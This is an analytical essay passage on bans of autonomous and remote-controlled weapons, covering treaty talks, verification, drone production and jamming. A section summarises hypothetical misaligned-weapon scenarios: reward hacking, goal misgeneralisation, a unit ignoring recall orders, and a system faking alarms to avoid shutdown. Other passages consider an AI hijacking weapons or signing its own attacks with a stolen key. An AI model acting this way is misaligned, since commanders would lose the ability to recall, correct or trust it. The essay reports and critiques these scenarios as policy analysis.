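Russell comes closest to that essay's concern when he mentions that intruders could hack autonomous weapons and turn them against their owners once a war has started. He lists this among practical objections and adds that military planners already take it seriously. He does not suggest that the intruder might be an AI, or that piloted drones have the same weakness.

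His fallback proposal shows how the choice of which danger to prevent affects the limits. In 2019 supporters and opponents of a ban met at the house of the physicist Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, and discussed a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had set a precedent by banning exploding ammunition weighing less than 400 grams. A similar rule would prohibit swarms of small drones that hunt people but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft.

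Russell considered the size limit better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to keep pushing against it, and he disliked conceding that machines may decide whom to kill. The limit has a more basic flaw for someone who fears that an AI will seize weapons, because it would leave the largest and most destructive ones available.

### A moral pledge

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had until then addressed only governments, asked AI companies and researchers to commit themselves. Signatories of its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals had signed when FLI announced the pledge, according to its press release (2018).

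The signatories first argued that people should never let a machine decide to take a human life, because there may then be nobody to hold responsible. The 2015 letter does not make this moral argument. The signatories then made a practical case, warning that autonomous weapons would make every country less stable, could become tools of oppression when linked to surveillance systems, and might start an arms race that the world does not know how to manage.

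They also objected that these weapons remove "the risk, attributability, and difficulty" of killing. Part of this objection applies to remote-controlled weapons too, although the pledge does not cover them. Remote control already removes most of the risk to the attacker, and investigators may struggle to trace a cheap unmarked drone whether or not it had a pilot. The moral claim does not apply to remote-controlled weapons, because a pilot still decides to kill and can stand trial for it.

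In 2020, two years after the pledge, Jones argued on behalf of FLI that a treaty would be useful practice for governing AGI. None of these documents includes that argument.

### A ban "to survive"

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who taught courses on peace and war at the University of North Carolina, presented the weapons as a threat to survival. But in *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2016 guest article in IEEE Spectrum, he argued that the danger was war between people and dismissed the idea of evil machines like those in movies.

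Gubrud's concern went back to 1988, when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. Human error seems to have been decisive, but he also blamed too much reliance on complex automated systems when time was short and the warnings were unclear. He feared that rival armies would secretly build networks of autonomous weapons that would interact in unforeseen ways. These networks might start a war by accident and escalate it faster than anyone could respond. He pointed out that in several Cold War crises, one or a few people had averted disaster by choosing not to take the next step.

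Scharre had suggested that countries could reduce this risk by agreeing on rules of the road and keeping people in the networks as "fail-safes". Gubrud doubted that people would stay calm while their machines were signalling an attack. By the time they recognised a false alarm, the weapons might already be fighting.

His solution included remote-controlled weapons. He acknowledged that many people find it horrific to kill from a distant cubicle, but thought human-controlled robotic weapons could often be as effective as autonomous ones. Altmann, who had joined him in calling for a ban on killer robots in 2004, also wanted limits on remote-controlled weapons.

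Gubrud and Altmann suggested that armies use cryptography to prove that an accountable person had controlled each weapon. Inspectors could then catch an army that had secretly let software make the decisions. An intruder would be harder to catch this way, because a digital signature proves only that the signer had the right key. An AI that had stolen the key could sign its own attacks.

### Alignment terms enter the weapons debate

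In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside discussed autonomous weapons as part of an AI race, in which competing countries hand more and more decisions to AI because they fear falling behind. They discussed "rogue AIs", systems that escape human control, as a separate problem. An arms race could make the problem of rogue AIs worse by getting armies used to trusting machines, but the weapons are not themselves rogue AIs.

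*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) treated the weapon itself as a possibly misaligned AI and applied concepts from alignment research, including reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation.

Developers can train an AI system by giving it a numerical score, called a reward, for doing well. Reward hacking occurs when the system finds a way to score highly without doing what the developers wanted. Colijn and Podar imagine an army that tells a weapon to reduce the enemy's presence and measures success by how little gunfire its microphones detect. The weapon gets a better score by attacking anything loud, including building sites and fireworks, even though the enemy is still there.

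In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training, even though the score may be sensible. Suppose that every column of trucks in a drone's training data belongs to the enemy. The drone could learn to follow columns of trucks instead of enemies, and nobody would notice during training because the two goals lead to the same behaviour. In use, it might follow a humanitarian aid convoy, as the surveillance drone does in one of Colijn and Podar's scenarios.

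Colijn and Podar also describe a "stop button problem", in which an autonomous unit ordered to defend a position at all costs ignores a recall order because withdrawing conflicts with its objective. In another scenario, a system performs well in tests but raises false alarms in the field to avoid being shut down for underperforming. They use these cases to criticise the CCW's 2024 draft, which they think relies too heavily on testing and human oversight.

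The criticism of testing is reasonable, since a test cannot reveal a failure that occurs only under conditions nobody thought to test. But the scenarios are invented, and Colijn and Podar report no experiments on weapons. Several scenarios also require a weapon that plans ahead or has a goal of staying switched on. A drone that attacks whatever matches its target profile may mistake a bus for a military truck, but it makes no plans that would give it a reason to resist its commander.

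These failures also give little reason to limit remote-controlled weapons, because the pilot makes the decision that the software would get wrong. The aid convoy is a partial exception. If a surveillance drone misidentified the convoy as an enemy column, a pilot who trusted the drone might bomb the convoy.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have also borrowed the language of AI safety. Verity Coyle spoke of "existential dangers" in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), although the concerns listed there are unlawful killing, biased algorithms and weaker accountability, none of which threatens the survival of humanity. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Pope Leo XIV and humanitarian groups also framed the issue as existential. AP itself mentioned the failure of the Geneva talks alongside warnings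 that AI systems could go rogue. The campaigners had not argued that the proposed treaty would protect people from rogue AI, though a reader could easily conclude that it would.

### Anthropic says Claude is not ready

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of the company's AI model, Claude. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Anthropic complained that the proposed contract did almost nothing to prevent the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

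In an essay published a month before his statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried about a few people commanding huge drone armies. In the statement, he argued mainly that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and offered to help the Pentagon make AI more reliable.

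The argument that AI is too unreliable for weapons weakens as AI improves, and it applies only to people who want to avoid mistakes. Russell told Crowder that a slaughterbot would need to be only 90%, or even 50%, reliable, since an attacker can always send more. Anthropic's position could therefore keep an immature system out of a careful army's weapons, but it would not deter a terrorist, who would accept the errors.

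Tegmark praised the refusal the next day but wanted the United States and the rest of the world to prohibit autonomous weapons, so that people's safety would not depend on one company's policy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he agreed that current AI is brittle but argued that even effective autonomous weapons would spread easily and fuel escalation. He also said that "all AI systems should be under meaningful human control", applying to all AI a standard that campaigners had developed for weapons.

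In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued, and Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In August she ruled that one of the designations was "illegal and baseless", as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* reported.

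On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained AI might shut down during an operation. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

These rulings concern the government's powers over its suppliers, and the judges did not have to decide how dangerous autonomous weapons are. But the Pentagon argued that even a supplier's limits on its AI threatened military operations, which is an obstacle to Bogosian's idea of weapons that refuse unlawful orders.

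### After the November conference

In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged countries to start treaty negotiations at the November conference. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) named terrorism, escalation and genocide as the dangers. It also mentioned preventing "the situation (and these systems)" from escaping meaningful human control, which could mean machines that outpace their operators or machines that act against them.

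When the conference ended without a mandate for a binding treaty, Tegmark called the outcome an "empty agreement". He complained that governments had settled for a 14th year of talks, and urged those that wanted a treaty to "take the issue elsewhere", to an assembly that would listen to the majority. His statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), does not mention AI takeover. In a separate statement three days earlier, the institute had condemned Anthropic for racing to develop AI that can build itself.

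Anna Hehir, who leads FLI's work on military AI, also emphasised the spread of the weapons. She told NPR that individuals and criminal groups could easily buy or even make them, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

Tegmark claims in his statement that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". Journalists covering the conference were more cautious. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, including the drones that Ukrainian civilians described as hunting them. AP cited activists as saying that armies had used drones that strike independently in a few cases but had not deployed them widely.

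Piloted and semi-autonomous drones are doing great harm. Mother Jones cites a UN report that attributes more than 80% of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes, some by semi-autonomous drones. Many drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last 500 metres. Attacking civilians with such a drone is already a war crime, but the treaty FLI wants would leave the drone itself legal if a person had chosen the target.

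Among the main ways of presenting the case, only the AI Horizon essay's leads to a ban on remote-controlled weapons:

| Framing | Danger | Limit it implies | Does it cover remote-controlled weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race and cheap spread (2015 letter) | Every army, then terrorists and dictators, gets autonomous weapons | Ban on offensive autonomous weapons | No, the definition excludes them |
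| Scalable killing (*Slaughterbots* and Russell) | A few people kill thousands or millions | Ban on lethal autonomous weapons, or at least on small anti-personnel ones | No, because each needs a pilot |
| Moral responsibility (2018 pledge) | Machines decide to kill and nobody answers for it | Refusal to build or support the weapons; national and international law | No, because a person decides |
| Accidental war (Gubrud) | Networks of weapons start or escalate a war | Ban with verified human control | No, they are the alternative |
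| AI race (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Competition pushes countries to hand decisions to AI | Human oversight and international coordination | Not directly |
| Misaligned weapons (Colijn and Podar) | The weapon's own AI pursues the wrong goal | Regulation of targeting algorithms and stronger oversight | Only where AI advises the pilot |
| Unreliability (Anthropic) | AI makes mistakes that kill soldiers and civilians | No Claude in fully autonomous weapons for now | No, Anthropic supports partial autonomy |
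| Practice for AGI (Jones) | Countries fail to prevent a reckless race to AGI | Treaty on autonomous weapons | No |
| Hijacking (AI Horizon essay) | A hostile AI takes over weapons through computer networks | Ban on both kinds of weapon | Yes |

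## Could a ban be agreed, checked and kept?

In 1995 governments used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to ban lasers designed to blind people. Few armies had such weapons, and armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, so they gave up little. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention since 2014 without agreeing to ban any. The strongest armies would have to give up much more under a ban on autonomous weapons, and a ban on remote-controlled weapons would take away arms that Russia and Ukraine use every day.

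### Who wants binding rules?

The United States has long preferred voluntary restraint. In 2021 it rejected a binding agreement and proposed a "code of conduct" instead, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Two years later, 33 countries in the Americas called for a treaty like those on landmines and cluster bombs, but Breaking Defense (2023) predicted that the United States would argue for voluntary restraint again.

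Russia sees even less need for new rules. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, because the law of war already covers these weapons. He also said the weapons could reduce the harm war does, according to the United Nations transcript.

Most other governments want something stronger. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second in 2024 by 166 to 3. The second only set up informal consultations, because the United States and a few others strongly opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, Anews reported.

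These majorities include countries that want very different things. In 2018 China supported a ban but proposed to define the weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to change their own behaviour through learning. A treaty with that definition would be easy to agree on, but it would ban hardly any real weapons.

### What the experts agreed in September

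The CCW's expert group met for 30 days over three years, and on 4 September 2026 it adopted a final report by consensus. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result". The experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, on the need for human control and judgement to comply with the law, and on measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

Delegates at the UN talks reached consensus partly by cutting parts of the text. Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and also removed a requirement that a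 person check AI-identified military targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Brazil complained that the final version did not even restate the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

The deletion of design and development matters most to someone who fears that an AI will seize weapons. If a treaty only regulates how armies use autonomous weapons, they can still build and store as many as they like. An intruder who took over those weapons would have no reason to follow the rules on use, even if commanders did.

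Supporters of a treaty still thought the text was good enough to start from. By then 76 states wanted negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Austria told the September meeting that another round of discussion would not settle anything. Panama suggested that the experts meet for no more than five days if they were only going to repeat themselves.

The United States wanted a multi-year mandate with more meetings, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. India also wanted more time, and asked other states to remember that countries face different threats. Singapore said it shared the hope for binding rules, but objected that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out.

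### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations. Campaigners wanted a treaty within a year, while in early October the United States had suggested five years, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026).

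Russia first objected to outside observers and then demanded many changes to the final document. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Russians were deliberately wasting time, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. The talks ended shortly before five on Saturday morning.

Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding, but any member can still block the result.

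The middle powers' positions are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that the *Guardian* listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, and Ukraine, China and Iran among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But the German foreign ministry told the news site heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol and would also consider other mandates, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. A state also risks little by being open to a treaty that Russia is certain to block.

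The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the missed opportunity. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the ICRC considered clear rules on autonomous weapons more urgent because AI systems were showing that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. AI safety advocates would recognise that reason. After the conference, Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, repeated that the organisation wants red lines and not a ban on every autonomous weapon, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

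Supporters could now go to the General Assembly or negotiate among themselves, as countries did for landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. They probably could without a veto, but Singapore's objection would then apply in full. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions between countries.

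### Has any government proposed banning remote control?

No government appears to have proposed a ban on remote-controlled weapons in these talks. The expert group's mandate covers only autonomous weapons, and many delegations treat a human operator as the solution.

Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major and critic of the ban, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* that the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft might feel so detached from their decisions that they lose effective control. She wanted states to say more precisely which loss of control they feared, and argued that existing law already rules out weapons that behave unpredictably. She did not conclude that armies should give up remotely piloted aircraft.

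Any CCW member may propose a protocol on another kind of conventional weapon, so a government could propose one on remote-controlled weapons. The nearest existing rules only limit trade. Since 1987 a group of exporting countries has restricted sales of missiles and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, though the United States loosened its interpretation of these limits for drones in 2020. In 2016 more than 40 governments signed an American-led declaration on responsible exports and use of armed drones. The declaration has no legal force and does not call for eliminating them.

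### What an inspector could see

An inspector who finds a small armoured vehicle with a machine gun on top can see that it is armed and has no room inside for a crew. If a treaty bans both remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, that is enough for her to report a violation.

If the treaty bans only autonomous weapons, the inspector has to find out whether the vehicle's software requires someone to approve each shot, because the camera, computer and gun would be the same either way. The officers could demonstrate the vehicle with the approval step switched on, then switch it off after she leaves. Even if they let her read the code, they could install another version the next day.

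The wording of the treaty affects what an inspector has to look for. The expert group's draft of December 2025 describes a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Under a definition based on what a weapon can do, a vehicle with an autonomous mode would count even if nobody used that mode. Checking a rule about use would instead require evidence from the battlefield, where the attacker holds most of the records and the weapon has often been destroyed in the attack.

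Checking more weapons would not solve this problem. Suppose that an army owns 100,000 drones and has secretly altered 1% of them. If an inspector picks 300 at random, the chance that she picks at least one altered drone is:

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

That is a good result if she can recognise an altered drone. She could recognise a forbidden warhead, but if the alteration is a program that the army loads just before an attack, she could examine all 100,000 drones and find nothing.

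So the wider ban is easier to check, though governments are much less likely to accept it. It also has gaps, because crewed aircraft can be converted to remote control, as the US Air Force has done with old F-16 fighters that it uses as targets. Small drones are also so easy to hide that inspectors would have to visit ordinary warehouses and workshops as well as air bases.

### Hobby drones and state arsenals

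The small attack drones in Ukraine descend from racing drones built by hobbyists. They use much the same motors, batteries, cameras and radios, many of them made in China for civilian customers. Ukraine's security service reportedly used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that anyone can download, in its 2025 raid on Russian airfields. The Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq by 2016.

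A treaty could not abolish drones without also ending their use in crop spraying, aerial filming and deliveries. A ban would have to apply to drones fitted with weapons, and a skilled person can fit a weapon to a drone in an afternoon.

The usual reply, that amateur weapons differ from state arsenals, is fairly good. Chemical weapons law faces a similar problem because the chlorine that purifies water can also kill people. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets industry use chlorine but forbids anyone to use it as a weapon. A few people have broken this rule, but most armies no longer keep poison gas. Similarly, a drone treaty could prevent an army from keeping 50,000 drones even if it failed to stop a terrorist with five.

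The difference is even larger if the danger is a hostile AI. An army's drones, which the AI could try to seize, come with military explosives, trained staff and computers that connect many of the drones. With human help, the AI could assemble an arsenal from hobby drones instead, but it would have to find their owners, get explosives and find somebody to attach them.

A government that broke a ban might be able to rebuild its arsenal quickly. Ukraine said it made more than 2 million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day. At that rate, a country could replace 100,000 drones in less than three weeks. A large armed drone such as the American Reaper takes far longer to build and needs a runway, so a ban on large drones would be harder to reverse than a ban on small ones.

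### Are arsenals still small enough to limit?

The AI Horizon essay describes arsenals as "very limited", which is clearly wrong for Ukraine and Russia now. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. President Putin said Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. Both governments had reasons to exaggerate, and outsiders cannot check the totals, but even a tenth of these numbers would be a large arsenal.

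Countries at peace are also buying drones in large numbers. In November 2025 the US Army's civilian head, Dan Driscoll, said the Army aimed to buy at least a million drones within two or three years. It was then buying about 50,000 a year. Many of these drones will carry only cameras, but soldiers in Ukraine have shown that a camera drone can easily carry a grenade.

Production figures overstate how many drones an intruder could seize at once, because armies at war use them up quickly. If Ukraine kept a month's supply at its 2024 rate of production, it would have about 165,000 drones. Most would be in boxes without batteries or warheads, scattered among many units. A peacetime army that bought and stored a million drones might eventually have more within an intruder's reach, although stored drones are easier to keep unarmed.

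The essay's premise holds up better for fully autonomous weapons, which activists cited by AP say armies have not yet deployed widely. This may be gradually changing. Experts told RBC-Ukraine that Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers still expected a human to decide whether to strike.

The basic long-range attack drone, a very common weapon, is neither remote-controlled nor autonomous. It flies to coordinates that staff enter before launch. No pilot aims it over a link, and it does not choose targets with its sensors. Russia has fired more than 800 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine in a single night. Many cruise missiles work the same way as the basic drones. An AI that could alter the coordinates might find these weapons just as useful as those the essay proposes to ban, and a treaty would need a third category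 to include them.

### How jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

A drone is easiest to jam just before it hits its target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the pilot's signal is faintest when the drone has flown furthest from the pilot, and the enemy's jammer is usually close to whatever the drone is attacking. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away, the jammer is 500 metres away, and both transmit with the same power, the jamming reaches the drone much more strongly:

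(10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400 times

Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare.

Pilots can get around jamming by changing frequencies, using relay drones or trailing a fibre-optic cable. A cable cannot be jammed, but it adds weight and can snag or break. Another option is software that takes over for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

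Take the middle of each range and a drone that costs $500. At a 15% success rate, each hit costs:

$500 ÷ 0.15 = $3,333

If software raises the success rate to 75%, an army could pay up to $2,500 per drone, $2,000 more than for a drone without it, before each hit became more expensive. The software and its computer cost far less than $2,000, so armies have a very strong reason to install them.

A drone that only follows a target its pilot has chosen is not an autonomous weapon by the Red Cross's definition. Its designers could program it to crash, turn back or look for another truck if the one it is following disappears behind a building. The last option might take only a small change to the code, and it would make the drone autonomous.

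Armies would therefore have the most reason to break a ban on autonomous weapons where jamming is heaviest. The ban would be more likely to last if it clearly allowed drones to lock on to a target that a person has chosen, because armies would then keep most of the benefit of autonomy. A ban on remote-controlled weapons would rule out that compromise, and armies would have to go back to artillery, crewed vehicles and infantry.

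### What armies would have to give up

A ban would most directly harm soldiers. A drone pilot can attack a trench from a cellar several kilometres away. Without drones, soldiers have to get much closer or fire shells, which are often less accurate. This matters especially to Ukraine, which has a much smaller population than Russia and uses machines to make up for its shortage of infantry. A ban would still allow unarmed robots to bring supplies and carry out the wounded, so it would not put every soldier back in danger.

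The comprehensive ban in the AI Horizon essay would also weaken defence. Ukraine shoots down Russian attack drones with remote-controlled interceptor drones, some of which use software to home in as they approach the target. These interceptors cost a few thousand dollars each, while an American Patriot missile costs several million. Ukraine would lose them under the ban. People on site could still fire guns, but a gun protects a much smaller area than an interceptor.

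Some defences cannot wait for people. A ship's radar might first detect a missile flying just above the waves at about 27 kilometres. If the missile flies at 680 metres per second, twice the speed of sound, the crew has:

27,000 ÷ 680 = about 40 seconds

A sailor could approve one shot in that time. But if ten missiles arrived together from different directions, they might sink the ship while the sailor was still approving shots one by one. Most proposals therefore allow automatic defence against missiles.

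An army that gave up these weapons while its rival kept them would face all these disadvantages and still have to fight the rival's drones. Treaty drafters can reduce this risk by making a ban take effect only after the most important countries have joined. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires 44 listed countries to ratify it first, and it has still not entered into force. A drone ban with the same condition would protect its members from disarming alone, but Russia or the United States could stop it from ever taking effect.

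### The landmine treaty loses members

Countries that have joined and obeyed a treaty may still leave it when they face a military threat. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Lithuania had already left the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025. ThePrint mentioned the landmine withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the talks on autonomous weapons.

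To leave the treaty, a member only has to give six months' notice, but if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty has no provision for this.

The same could happen to a drone ban, probably sooner. Drones, unlike mines, are useful to attackers as well as defenders, and in almost every kind of battle. A country that expected an invasion would want them back and could have them in weeks.

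The landmine treaty was still worth having for most of its members. About 160 countries remain in it, and members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The countries that left have to buy or make new mines. Even if a drone ban broke down after 20 years, an AI would have had far fewer weapons to seize in the meantime. But governments would be most likely to leave in a crisis between great powers, which may also be when they take the greatest risks with AI.

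### Limits that might last

Governments are more likely to keep a limit if they lose little by obeying it while a rival cheats. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people comes closer to meeting that condition than a general ban. The ICRC (2026) would pair it with a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which are military however they are used. The rule would exclude a house or bridge that becomes a target because soldiers are using it. An army could keep its missile defences and tank-hunting drones. It would lose drones that hunt infantry by themselves, which is a real sacrifice, but it could still send piloted ones.

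Secret violations would be hard to detect, because an anti-tank drone needs only new software and perhaps a different charge to attack people. Repeated violations on a battlefield might be easier to notice from captured drones and the pattern of attacks. Such a rule might therefore work like the ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors and depends on armies not wanting the weapon very much.

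Limits on the number of large armed drones would be easier to check. Governments can count aircraft on a runway using satellite images, and nobody can build a replacement fleet in a month. The United States might accept a high limit that also applied to China, but it would want one that kept it ahead of China, which China would not want.

An army doesn't need a treaty to arm its weapons by hand, store warheads separately or keep idle drones off networks. If an AI hijacks an army's weapons, that army is likely to be among the first victims, so it has its own reason to take these precautions even if no other country does. The precautions slow its response to a surprise attack, but it can decide whether the danger of hijacking justifies the delay.

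Human control over nuclear weapons is the limit with the widest support. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, and the United States and China made a similar commitment in 2024. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

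The United States, Britain, France and Russia all voted against the resolution. The first three had already promised not to let machines launch missiles, so their votes probably did not mean that they wanted to allow it. A government can accept a limit and still refuse to let the General Assembly impose it, especially in a resolution that also looks forward to "the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

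Inspectors would struggle to confirm that a nuclear power is keeping such a promise. But leaders have little wish to hand the launch decision to a machine, and a country whose submarines would survive a first strike has no need to respond within minutes. The temptation to do so is greater for a country that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the same strike. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, but its designers reportedly kept people in it. If sensors detected a nuclear attack and contact with the leadership was lost, a small crew in a bunker could order the surviving missiles to launch.

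The United States does not meet the AI Horizon essay's stricter standard, which rules out any remote operation of nuclear weapons. The officers who would launch the country's 400 land-based missiles sit in underground control centres several kilometres from the silos and send their commands by cable. To comply, the Air Force would have to put a crew at every silo or give up the missiles. Submarines and bombers could stay, because the people who fire their weapons are on board.
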